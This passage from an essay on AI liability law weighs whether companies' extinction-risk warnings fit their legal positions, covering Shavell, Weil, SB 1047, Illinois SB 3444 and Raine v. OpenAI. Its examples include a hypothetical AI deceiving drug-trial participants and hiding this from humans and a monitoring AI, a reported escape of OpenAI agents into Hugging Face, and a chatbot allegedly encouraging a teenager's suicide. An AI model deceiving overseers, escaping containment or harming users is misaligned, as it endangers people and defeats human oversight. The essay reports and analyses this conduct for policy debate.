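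Amodei also concedes in a footnote that a company can exert this kind of influence from second place, though less powerfully. This weakens the case for building the most advanced models. thezvi cites the concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate, so spreading them doesn't justify speeding up the race. He grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't.

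The conclusion also depends heavily on how much Anthropic's leaders trust themselves. Another commenter guessed that Amodei puts the risk below 1% if Anthropic gets there first under his leadership. If the chance of success were 99% with Anthropic and 60% with a rival, competing would be justified even if it lowered everyone's chances by 19 points. But nearly every founder believes that his company is more responsible than its competitors, and self-interest can easily distort that belief. A rival could reason the same way about itself, and then both would race.

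Stopping alone might also achieve more than the argument assumes. If the leading AI company closed its laboratory and said publicly that nobody could make the technology safe, governments might take that warning more seriously than another essay. Amodei would probably answer that the effect would be temporary, and that China would keep building AI regardless of what American companies did. He regards a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. But he also says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That may leave room for American companies to slow down together for a few months without losing their lead, which is roughly what he now proposes.

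Amodei already preferred collective restraint in 2017, four years before he had a company of his own, which is some evidence that he didn't invent this position to protect Anthropic. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that year, he said he hoped that AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety as their number grew. He also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body to keep an arms race from ending in catastrophe. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

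His view on the timing of a general pause is less consistent with his company's early policy. He now writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the time gained. Yet Anthropic promised that same year to pause its own training under certain conditions. The two positions are compatible if he saw the promise as insurance against a sudden jump in capabilities. But in that case the promise should have become more useful as models grew more powerful, and Anthropic dropped it instead.

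The argument for racing may be sound, but it makes belief much harder to test. If a leader who feared extinction had no such argument, we would expect him to stop, and a decision to continue would count strongly against his sincerity. Because the argument gives him a reason to continue, we expect him to act as someone who only wants money would. Suppose a sincere leader would keep racing 90% of the time and an insincere one 95% of the time. Another year of racing would then lower the odds that a leader is sincere by only about 5%.

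Some choices are still evidence of what a company believes, because the argument for racing gives no reason to avoid them. A company that fears extinction can support rules that would bind it as much as its rivals, let outsiders check its claims, and give its safety researchers the computing power it promised them. It can also use any lead it has to move more cautiously, as Anthropic did with Mythos, if Amodei's account is right. OpenAI could have given the Superalignment team far more of its computing power in 2023 without leaving the race, so the argument for racing is a poor excuse for breaking its promise.

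Amodei says that if Anthropic concluded that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". Outsiders can't test this promise because he hasn't said what would convince him. He could publish the results that would convince him, such as repeated failures to remove deception from a model, and let METR judge whether they had occurred. A leader who meant the promise would lose little by doing this now. It would also make it much harder for him to change the criteria later, when the model in question might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

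## Whether belief in extreme risk implies accepting liability for present harm

Someone who delays a new model because it might help to kill everyone could still, without contradiction, refuse to pay a user whom an earlier model injured. A sincere believer might give several reasons for the refusal:

- Extinction would be so much worse than other harms that it deserves nearly all of a company's attention.
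- No court could compensate anyone after an extinction, so only precautions can help.
- Existing law already covers ordinary injuries.
- Damages would weaken a careful company against careless rivals.

All of these have some force, but none of them justifies immunity from ordinary claims without further assumptions.

### The scale of extinction

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and a company can cut that chance to 0.999%. That is a reduction of 1 in 100,000, which would save 80,000 lives on average. A company that prevented every death connected with its chatbot would probably save far fewer. Some believers also count people who might be born later, which makes the 80,000 figure much larger.

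Nobody can measure the 1% or the thousandth, and Karnofsky had good reason to distrust arguments that rest on enormous made-up numbers. Still, a safety researcher with a free year who could achieve a reduction like this should probably spend it on reducing extinction risk. The calculation is a good reason for a company to put its best people on catastrophic risk, and to leave defamation out of its framework and to another team.

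The chance to reduce extinction risk is a much worse reason not to pay someone the company has already injured. A believer could try to justify refusing by comparing the payment with the cost of reducing the risk. If $1 billion spent on safety saved 80,000 lives in expectation, each would cost $12,500, and a $10 million award to a bereaved family would use money that could have saved 800 people. But by the same calculation, the company shouldn't spend money on advertising or executive bonuses either, and if it kept paying for those, it would be using extinction risk as an excuse not to compensate people it had harmed. The money it withheld might not go to safety anyway. People who worked with OpenAI's Superalignment team said the team got far less computing power than the company had promised.

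The calculation also treats the family's claim as a request for a donation. A hospital that saves thousands of lives a year still owes compensation to a pedestrian whom its ambulance driver carelessly knocks down, however many patients the money would treat.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) partly supports the believer's view. He finds it plausible that for gigantic risks, such as a biological catastrophe, preventing harm and preserving benefits "swamp" fairness between the two sides in a lawsuit. However, he is discussing rules for gigantic risks, and most claims for defamation or discrimination don't involve one. To defeat those claims, a believer would have to show that paying them makes extinction noticeably more likely. The argument about careless rivals is an attempt to show this.

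### Harms too large to pay for

Extinction would leave nobody to sue and no court to hear the case. Liability would also fall short in a smaller disaster if the damages exceeded what the company was worth, because the company couldn't pay them in full. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with safety regulation on four points: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay in full for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run. Liability works well when the company understands the risk better than officials do, can pay for the harm, and expects its victims to sue. Regulation works better when the company could not pay or would probably escape a lawsuit.

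In the companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), he put the argument into mathematics. A company spends an amount *x* on care, and *p(x)*, the probability of an accident, falls as it spends more. An accident does harm *h*. Society wants the total of the spending and the expected harm to be as small as possible:

*x + p(x)h*

The company cares about what it will have to pay. If its assets are *y* and the chance that victims sue is *q*, it makes a different total as small as possible:

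*x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}*

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. If victims are certain to sue and the company can pay in full, the two totals are equal and the company takes exactly as much care as society would want; otherwise it takes too little.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance of causing $50 trillion in harm, for an expected harm of $50 billion. Even if the victims are certain to sue, the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected damages are only $1 billion. Liability therefore provides 2% of the deterrence it would if the company could pay for all the harm. If a $2 billion safeguard would halve the risk, it would reduce expected harm by $25 billion but the company's expected damages by only $500 million, so a company that considered only money wouldn't buy it. Liability doesn't deter extinction at all, because no one would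 be left to sue.

A company's owners would also die in an extinction, and the formula doesn't account for this. Leaders who fear extinction may buy the safeguard even if the law doesn't require it. But rules have to work for companies whose leaders aren't afraid, or who set that fear aside when a rival gets close. Someone who believes in extreme risk therefore has a good argument for rules that apply before a catastrophe.

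The argument doesn't apply to harms that the company can afford to pay for. If the same company has a 10% chance of causing $10 million in harm, and the victims are certain to sue, the expected harm and the expected damages are both $1 million, which leaves no shortfall for regulation to correct.

In ordinary cases, when companies pay less than the harm they cause, it's usually because many victims never sue. They may not know that an AI system was involved, or the claim may be worth less than the lawyer's fee. Shavell's later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2008), explains that courts can restore the incentive by dividing the harm by the probability that a victim sues. If one victim in four sues, the company should pay each of those who do four times the harm. The same analysis therefore supports increasing liability for present harm where it is too weak.

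Shavell also did not think that regulation should generally replace liability. In his model the regulator can't see how much harm each company might do, so it has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. If companies are also liable, the dangerous ones have a reason to do more than the standard requires, and the regulator can set the standard lower.

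He illustrated this with companies that might each do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard required each company to spend $86.12 on care. If each had $80,000 in assets and victims sued 90% of the time, liability alone worked better than that standard, and the best policy combined liability with a standard of $70. If each had $60,000 and victims sued half the time, regulation alone was best and liability added nothing.

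A believer could reasonably say that catastrophic risk is like the last case, because liability at 2% of its full strength adds so little. But injuries from a chatbot are much closer to the case in which liability and regulation work best together. Shavell also observed that obeying a regulation generally doesn't make a company immune from lawsuits. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts typically treat obedience as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. They accept that a legislature may grant immunity to companies that follow the rules, but they urge caution.

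### Whether existing law is enough

The claim that the law already covers ordinary injuries is partly true. Van der Merwe and colleagues think an American court could plausibly find an AI company negligent if a computer worm escaped from one of its tests, if a model hacked into bank accounts after a user told it to make money, or if a criminal used a model the company had released without reasonable safeguards.

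A company's warnings might also be used against it when someone else misuses its technology. A court will usually excuse the company if the misuse was unforeseeable, but that is harder to argue when the company has publicly warned of such misuse. The warnings are therefore a slightly costlier signal of belief than they first appear.

A framework might have a similar effect. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI safety standards already carry legal force, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common. If several companies promise the same test and one skips it, the victims could cite the promise. But this would mostly help victims of the dangers the frameworks cover. Someone harmed by a chatbot would find little in them about what reasonable care for its users involves.

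Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the best foundation for AI liability but finds two serious gaps in it. He calls one the "remedial black-hole problem". Suppose a company carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, or a chatbot that has sexualised conversations with a child and causes severe distress. He thinks neither victim could recover damages under existing rules, because negligence law protects people from purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. He wants courts to recognise a duty not to carelessly release an AI agent that does what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

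The other gap concerns proof. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, his parents must prove both that it did so and that the company was careless. Ramakrishnan expects they could usually find enough evidence to get their case to a jury. But finding it takes time and money, which lowers the settlement they can expect and may discourage them from suing. When a chatbot behaves this badly, he would let a jury infer carelessness from its behavior alone.

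Product liability might fill some of the gaps, but when he wrote, no state court had clearly settled whether software counts as a product. Even if it does, the law might not cover stolen models or models that a company uses only internally.

Someone who thinks these gaps are small could reasonably oppose a new liability law. But that argument holds only if injured people can use existing law, so a company that tells a legislature negligence law is enough can't consistently tell a judge that it owes its users no duty of care.

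### Careful companies and careless rivals

For someone who fears extinction, the argument about rivals is the most important. If paying damages slows the most careful company, a careless one might build the most powerful AI first, which would put everyone in more danger. Whether damages have this effect depends on the kind of liability.

Suppose a careful company spends $1 billion on precautions and still causes $1 billion of harm. Its careless rival spends nothing and causes $4 billion of harm. The table uses these invented figures to show what each company pays in total if every victim sues and the courts make no mistakes.

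| | Careful company | Careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $1 billion | Nothing |
| Liability for negligence | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Strict liability | $2 billion | $4 billion |

Without liability, the careless company has an advantage of $1 billion. Negligence liability reverses that advantage because, as Shavell explains, a company that takes the care the law requires pays no damages. Even strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, leaves the careful company better off than its rival. In these simple conditions, a careful company should want its competitors to face liability and be willing to face it too.

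Real conditions are less favorable. Courts sometimes find careful companies negligent, and a company has to pay its lawyers even when it wins. A start-up with $100 million can't pay $4 billion in damages, so it has less to fear than a large company that causes the same harm. A foreign rival may have no assets that an American court can reach. Anyone can copy a model whose weights are public, including people whom victims will never find.

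These are good reasons to worry about liability that falls only on the largest American companies, but most of them are reasons to extend it to other developers, for example by requiring every developer to carry insurance. The argument also depends on damages being large enough to affect the race. A hundred awards of $10 million would come to $1 billion, just over 1% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its share sale. A company that can delay its next model by six weeks can probably afford that too. The argument is stronger for copyright claims, which could cost much more because a model may be trained on millions of works.

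Under negligence liability, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no financial reason to limit how widely it offers a product. If a careful chatbot still seriously harms one user in a million, a company with 500 million users will harm 500 of them and might owe them nothing. Shavell calls this an excessive level of activity, and lists research and development among the things courts find hard to include in a standard of care. Strict liability would make the company count all this harm as a cost.

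Ramakrishnan replies that strict liability would also make a developer ignore much of the good it does. A model that finds flaws in software can help both hackers and the people who defend hospitals from them. The developer would have to pay for the damage from attacks but would collect only a small part of what the defences are worth, so it might withhold a model that does more good than harm. People who fear AI-assisted attacks have a particular reason to care about this, because the withheld model could have helped to prevent them.

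### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the fact that courts can't deal with a catastrophe afterwards. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he treats the danger from AI as economists treat pollution, as a cost that a company imposes on other people and should have to bear itself. He works mainly on climate change law, according to the introduction to his podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

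He favors a tax on carbon dioxide because a government can estimate the damage a ton does but can't trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, he thinks it's hard to say in advance how much danger a given training run adds, but people will often be able to trace the harm a system does to whoever built or used it. So he would rather make companies pay after something goes wrong.

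Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters after which compensation would be impossible, so ordinary damages can't cover it. The paper therefore proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the company should pay for that risk as well as for the actual harm. The extra payments would be punitive damages, which courts now award mainly to punish malicious or reckless behavior.

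In his example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI monitoring it. The drug badly injures 100 people, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the 100 people would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

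Weil combines this with two other changes. The first is strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, he compares AI developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger, who must pay for injuries they cause even if they were careful. The second is compulsory insurance, with requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find affordable insurance nor raise enough money to cover itself would not be allowed to release the model. The insurance requirement would also reduce the advantage of poor and careless rivals. Weil was still promoting all three ideas in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) announced a talk by him.

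If Weil is right, belief in extreme risk is a reason to want more liability, including for some present harms. Suppose a company trains a chatbot never to encourage suicide, but the chatbot encourages a user to do it over several months of conversation, and the user dies. The company has failed to control its model, and someone who fears loss of control should be alarmed by that failure as well as by the death. Under Weil's scheme, a court could raise the damages if it found that the same weakness might lead to a catastrophe in a more powerful system the company was already running. A copyright claim would rarely justify such an increase, because copying a novel is little evidence of whether a model might escape its developer's control.

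### Objections to the proposal

Courts could not easily adopt Weil's scheme under current law. They usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are a high multiple of the ordinary damages. In the drug trial, the multiple is 200. Weil accepts both points but thinks that state courts could change the rules and that legislatures certainly could.

The award would also depend on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to estimate. If the jury in the drug case put it at 0.02%, the punitive damages would be $200 million, and at 2% they would be $20 billion. Weil answers that every policy on catastrophic risk relies on some such estimate, and that a jury would at least know how a particular system had failed. This is true, but a regulator that misjudges the risk can revise its rule, whereas a company can't easily recover $20 billion it paid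 because of one jury's guess.

The $2 billion award in Weil's example matches the expected harm only if every use of such a system ends in a lawsuit. Suppose only one system in ten causes a small accident that victims can sue over. The company then expects to pay $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk, and by Shavell's rule the award should be $20 billion. If only one system in a thousand causes such an accident, the award should be $2 trillion, more than a company worth $1 trillion could pay. So the judgment-proof problem returns when small accidents are rare. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if small accidents are unlikely to warn of the larger risk, though he sees no strong reason to expect that.

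Companies might also learn to prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without reducing the larger danger. For example, a developer could add a filter that stops its model from lying to patients but leave the model's underlying tendency to lie unchanged. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Weil agreed that this could happen. He proposed setting damages according to how closely the small harm and the large risk are linked. Under his proposal, damages would be high if the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe, and low if it would hardly affect that chance. A court would then need to estimate this link as well as the risk itself.

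Ramakrishnan's broader objection applies to ordinary liability too. Companies know more than anyone else about how their models go wrong, and society relies on them to look for new dangers, but whatever they find could become evidence in a lawsuit. A company may therefore decide not to study how often its chatbot worsens users' delusions, or not to publish the results. He concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse" as a way to govern the most advanced AI.

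The punitive damages Weil proposes would probably make this worse. An internal memo that put the chance of catastrophe at 2% could add billions of dollars to an award, so executives who were sincerely afraid would have a strong reason not to write down how afraid they were.

This objection to liability should trouble a believer in extreme risk more than any other, because nobody can guard against a danger that companies have decided not to look for. Ramakrishnan still wants negligence law to cover more injuries than it does now. He also wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make sure that companies investigate properly. If the law requires a study, a company can't avoid the evidence by declining to do it.

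In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil wrote that most people who objected to his proposals doubted either that AI posed a catastrophic risk or that the proposals were politically possible. Ramakrishnan, an important exception, counts biological catastrophe among the most salient risks of advanced AI but still prefers negligence to strict liability, and regulation to both. People who take the danger equally seriously can therefore disagree about liability because they disagree about what courts can do well.

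### What a company must add to the belief

What a believer has to assume depends on which kind of protection a company is asking for.

| What the company wants | What it needs to assume, besides extreme risk |
|---|---|
| To win a particular case | It took reasonable care, it did not cause the injury, or the law gives no remedy |
| No new strict liability | Negligence law covers enough, or strict liability would suppress products that do more good than harm |
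| A limit on damages for a catastrophe | Advance rules will replace the lost deterrence, and someone else will compensate the victims |
| Immunity if it follows safety rules | The rules deal with the same harm, and courts make costly mistakes |
| Immunity from claims for present harm | Payments would slow careful companies enough to raise the risk of catastrophe, and no narrower protection would prevent this |

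A company's defense in a particular case doesn't depend on its views about extinction risk. Someone who sincerely believes that AI poses an extreme risk can also believe that her company did nothing wrong in that case, and the court decides whether she is right.

The United States has already limited damages for a catastrophe, through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Nuclear power companies had to insure themselves up to a fixed amount, and the public carried the risk of anything larger. Weil thinks this would be a bad model for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can rely on rules instead of damages, but nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI safe. Someone who believes in extreme risk from AI ought to find this persuasive, since Anthropic admitted the same about very powerful AI in *Core Views on AI Safety*.

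People who worry about the courts argue for immunity in return for following rules. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that fear of lawsuits may suppress an innovation that benefits society more than it benefits the company. They think a company that meets safety standards set in advance should face no liability in some situations and smaller penalties in others. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI. Government-approved private bodies would certify developers who opt in, which would protect those developers from liability for their customers' misuse. But in *How Should AI Liability Work?* Ball also writes that most advocates of AI liability sincerely want a "race to the top" on safety, and that they have a point.

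This sort of bargain makes sense only if the standards cover the harm for which the company receives immunity. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons does not protect a suicidal teenager. If a company received immunity in return for that testing, the teenager's parents would lose their legal claim even though the teenager was no safer. The three companies' frameworks exclude present harms, so they are a poor basis for immunity from claims about those harms.

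The case for complete immunity from liability for present harm needs the most extra assumptions. Damages would have to be large enough to slow a careful company down, its careless rivals would have to escape them, and the rivals' lead would have to make a catastrophe more likely. Insurance, a public compensation fund or a limit on the largest copyright awards would all have to be inadequate. A fund is worth considering seriously because lawsuits are an expensive way to help injured people. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But a believer in extreme risk who objects to that waste should want a cheaper way to compensate the injured, with companies paying into the fund in proportion to the harm they cause.

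## How the companies have acted on liability

A company's positions on bills are better evidence of what it believes than its defenses in court, because it chooses which laws to support but not whether it gets sued. Bills about liability for catastrophes matter most, since catastrophes are the harms the companies warn about.

### SB 1047 in California

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill aimed at AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required each developer to write a safety and security protocol, much like a frontier safety framework, and allowed the state to sue over an inadequate one before anybody was hurt.

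In a letter to a committee chair on July 23, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as written. It asked for less enforcement before harm and proposed "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Under its proposal, the state would require developers to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but would not decide its contents. Officials could still step in early if a developer had no protocol, ignored it, lied about it or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, which the bill defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If a poor protocol had materially contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would share liability, "even if the catastrophe was partly precipitated by a downstream actor".

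Anthropic thought AI developers had a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses of their systems and take reasonable measures against them, because developers can train a system to refuse. It contrasted this with the case of a terrorist who plans an attack on a laptop, where courts rightly don't blame the manufacturer because the manufacturer had no realistic way to prevent it. A company that only wanted to limit its legal exposure would probably not have volunteered this argument, since a plaintiff could quote it against the company. Anthropic applied the argument only to catastrophes, but it works just as well for a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself, because a developer can also train a model not to do that.

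But Anthropic wanted the state to rely on liability for the harms that liability deters least, since, as Shavell showed, a company can't pay more than it is worth. Anthropic answered that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own policy had turned out ambiguous in many places the first time the company applied it to a product, and a state agency with no experience building such models might pick the wrong rules. This is a serious reason, and Shavell also favors liability where companies understand a risk better than officials do. It was also convenient for Anthropic, which would have written its own rules and paid only if something terrible happened.

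Some of the smaller requests are harder to connect with a fear of catastrophe. Anthropic wanted to narrow the bill's protection for whistleblowers and to give developers 15 days, rather than 72 hours, to report a safety incident. It said the shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. But someone who expects dangerous models within a few years should want incidents reported quickly.

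The legislature accepted many of these changes. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause harm, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, and Wiener believed he had dealt with Anthropic's core concerns. On August 21 Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain (Anthropic, 2024). One benefit he cited was the clearer standard of care, which tied a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol. He also listed stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators and insurance rules among the ways to make safety plans effective. Amodei did not fully endorse the bill, but he accepted more legal responsibility than Anthropic already had for the kind of harm the company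 warned about.

OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models because they affect national security, and warned that companies and engineers might leave California (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon did not mention liability. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener's reply was slightly unfair, because Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing rules on biological and nuclear risks, though he didn't call any particular safeguard unnecessary.

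Kwon also invited the states to legislate on biased hiring and deepfakes, while asking them to leave catastrophic risks to Congress. In this letter, at least, OpenAI was therefore not using talk of catastrophe to keep lawmakers from addressing present harms. Amodei wrote in his letter that he too would have preferred federal rules in theory, but feared that Congress would not act in time. Anyone at OpenAI who expected serious danger within a few years was taking a considerable risk by waiting for Congress.

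Google had objected earlier, in June, when its head of AI policy, Alice Friend, wrote to legislators and the governor's office that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks, according to Politico's *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). The objection is consistent with doubting the danger, but also with thinking only that the bill was badly designed.

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the legislature followed it in 2025 with SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the newer bill "much narrower" and "very light-touch". California got most of the transparency that Anthropic had asked for, but not the link between a company's protocol and its liability.

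### SB 3444 in Illinois

In April 2026 Anthropic came out against SB 3444, an Illinois bill backed by OpenAI that would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes (Fortune, 2026). PPC Land (2026) called OpenAI's support for the bill a notable shift, as the company had until then mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would exempt a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the model's tests. The bill defines a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,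 or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The table applies these rules to invented cases. In each, the developer has been careless but not reckless and has met the bill's conditions.

| What happens | Could victims still sue for negligence? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot contributes to one user's suicide | Yes |
| A model helps a terrorist make a chemical weapon that kills or seriously injures 80 people | Yes, unless property damage reaches $1 billion |
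| The same weapon kills 200 people | No |
| A criminal directs a model to hack a power grid, causing $2 billion in property damage | Probably, because a person was in charge |
| An AI agent does the same on its own | No |

SB 3444 would not have changed liability for the harm AI causes now, and would have shielded careless developers from liability only when the result was a disaster. For cyberattacks, it would have protected a developer that lost control of its model, but probably not one whose customer misused it. We would expect people who fear losing control of AI to want nearly the opposite.

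In July 2026, an incident resembling the second kind of critical harm occurred when OpenAI's agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage seems to have been far below $1 billion, so SB 3444 would not have applied even if it had been law. But in September, Amodei warned that a similar group of agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The bill could have shielded a careless developer from liability for such an event.

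SB 3444 did little to replace the lost deterrence with rules that apply in advance, and it provided no other way to compensate victims, such as required insurance or a victims' fund. The developer would write its own protocol, which had to include only an "illustrative summary" of what it might do if a model crossed a threshold. A developer with such a protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. The European requirements are more demanding, which is the best point in the bill's favor. But OpenAI had already signed the European code of practice and a testing agreement with the federal government, so it would probably have gained the protection with few new obligations.

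Even if the bill gave up almost nothing because liability hardly deters the worst catastrophes, as someone at OpenAI could say, the weak deterrent in the previous section's invented example still came to $1 billion in expected damages. That is a good financial reason for a company to want the bill, but it does nothing to make a catastrophe less likely.

OpenAI's support is also slight evidence for the belief claim, because it suggests that somebody there took the risk seriously. A company that thought AI catastrophes were impossible would have little reason to seek immunity from paying for them. But investors and insurers can ask for protection against a danger that the chief executive considers remote. The support counts more clearly against the conduct claim.

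Anthropic opposed the bill, although it would have received the same protection as OpenAI. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, said that a transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The word "all" was an exaggeration, since the bill covered only large disasters and excluded recklessness. Anthropic's opposition fits the letters it had written two years earlier, when it was responding to a different bill and had less money to lose. But it gave up little by opposing this one, which covered one state and might never have passed, and doing so helped it look more responsible than its main competitor.

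Anthropic reportedly preferred another Illinois bill, *SB3261* (2026), which would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection. Unlike the companies' frameworks, the bill addressed catastrophes and harm to children together.

According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on May 22 after several deadline extensions. Such a move usually means that a bill has stalled. In early July the governor signed a different law, SB 315. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* notes that SB 315 gives individuals no right to sue. Even so, it protects developers much less than SB 3444 would have, because it leaves existing legal claims in place.

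### The New York hearing

On October 5, 2026, the New York City Council questioned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta under oath. Council Speaker Julie Menin said the first three had agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to a CNBC report republished by Ya Libnan (2026). One proposal before the council would have let victims sue AI companies over foreseeable harm.

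The Chinese-language World Journal's *4大AI巨頭代表視訊出席公聽會 拒為災難風險定概率* gives the fullest account of the exchange on liability. Menin asked whether the companies would accept legal responsibility if an out-of-control AI killed or injured people, and only Google gave a fairly clear answer. She then asked the witnesses to raise their hands if their companies had insurance for such a catastrophe. When all four stayed silent, she asked whether the public would end up paying.

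CNBC quoted Friend, Google's witness, as saying that "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI". This is true, but it doesn't settle the difficult question of who must pay if an AI agent that nobody told to break the law causes a disaster. Existing law may give no clear answer.

The silence about insurance is awkward for companies that warn of catastrophe, and Weil would make such insurance compulsory. But the witnesses may not have known what insurance their employers had, or insurers may not have been willing to sell enough of it. A company's lawyers would also tell any witness not to accept liability under oath for an accident that hasn't happened. The witnesses' evasiveness is therefore weak evidence about whether the companies believe in extreme risk, although a company that wanted to accept responsibility for catastrophes had an easy opportunity to do so.

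Menin also asked each company to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's witness, Morgan Dwyer, said she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer had a point, since a company doesn't need an exact figure to know that it should be careful. But six months earlier, her company had been backing SB 3444, a bill to excuse developers from paying for some of these catastrophes. Dwyer could reasonably say that prevention matters more than compensation when the risk is extinction, but SB 3444 covered disasters starting at 100 serious injuries, and a disaster of that size would leave many survivors with medical bills.

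### Raine v. OpenAI

Lawsuits over present harm are weaker evidence of a belief in extreme risk, but they show how far a company will go to avoid paying for an ordinary injury. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, alleging that over several months ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They claimed defective design, failure to warn users and negligence.

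They also alleged that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model their son used, into about a week to launch ahead of a Google product. If so, the rush could also have weakened the catastrophic-risk tests that OpenAI's framework required for the same model, and the lawsuit might reveal that.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that Raine had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for anyone under 18 and prohibited bypassing its safeguards. It also said that he had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI relied as well on a clause in its terms limiting its liability, and on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what other people post.

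Most of these are ordinary arguments about what happened and who caused it, and an executive who fears extinction could sincerely believe all of them. But the clause or Section 230 might defeat the parents' claims even if OpenAI had been careless. If courts accepted such defenses generally, the companies could no longer say that existing law is enough to deal with present harm.

We shouldn't take every line of the answer as OpenAI's considered view, though. A defendant in California can lose a defense by leaving it out, so lawyers tend to include everything that might work. They have more choice about what they do afterwards. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the family for a list of the people who attended Raine's memorial, along with any videos and eulogies. Defense lawyers sometimes look for witnesses this way, but it is hard to see how the request served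 a mission to benefit humanity, and OpenAI could have told its lawyers not to make it.

OpenAI was more candid outside court. On the day the parents sued, it published a post conceding that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training degraded. OpenAI treated this as a product problem, which it was, but a model that gradually stops following its training is also a small example of what people who fear loss of control worry about.

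### Garcia v. Character Technologies

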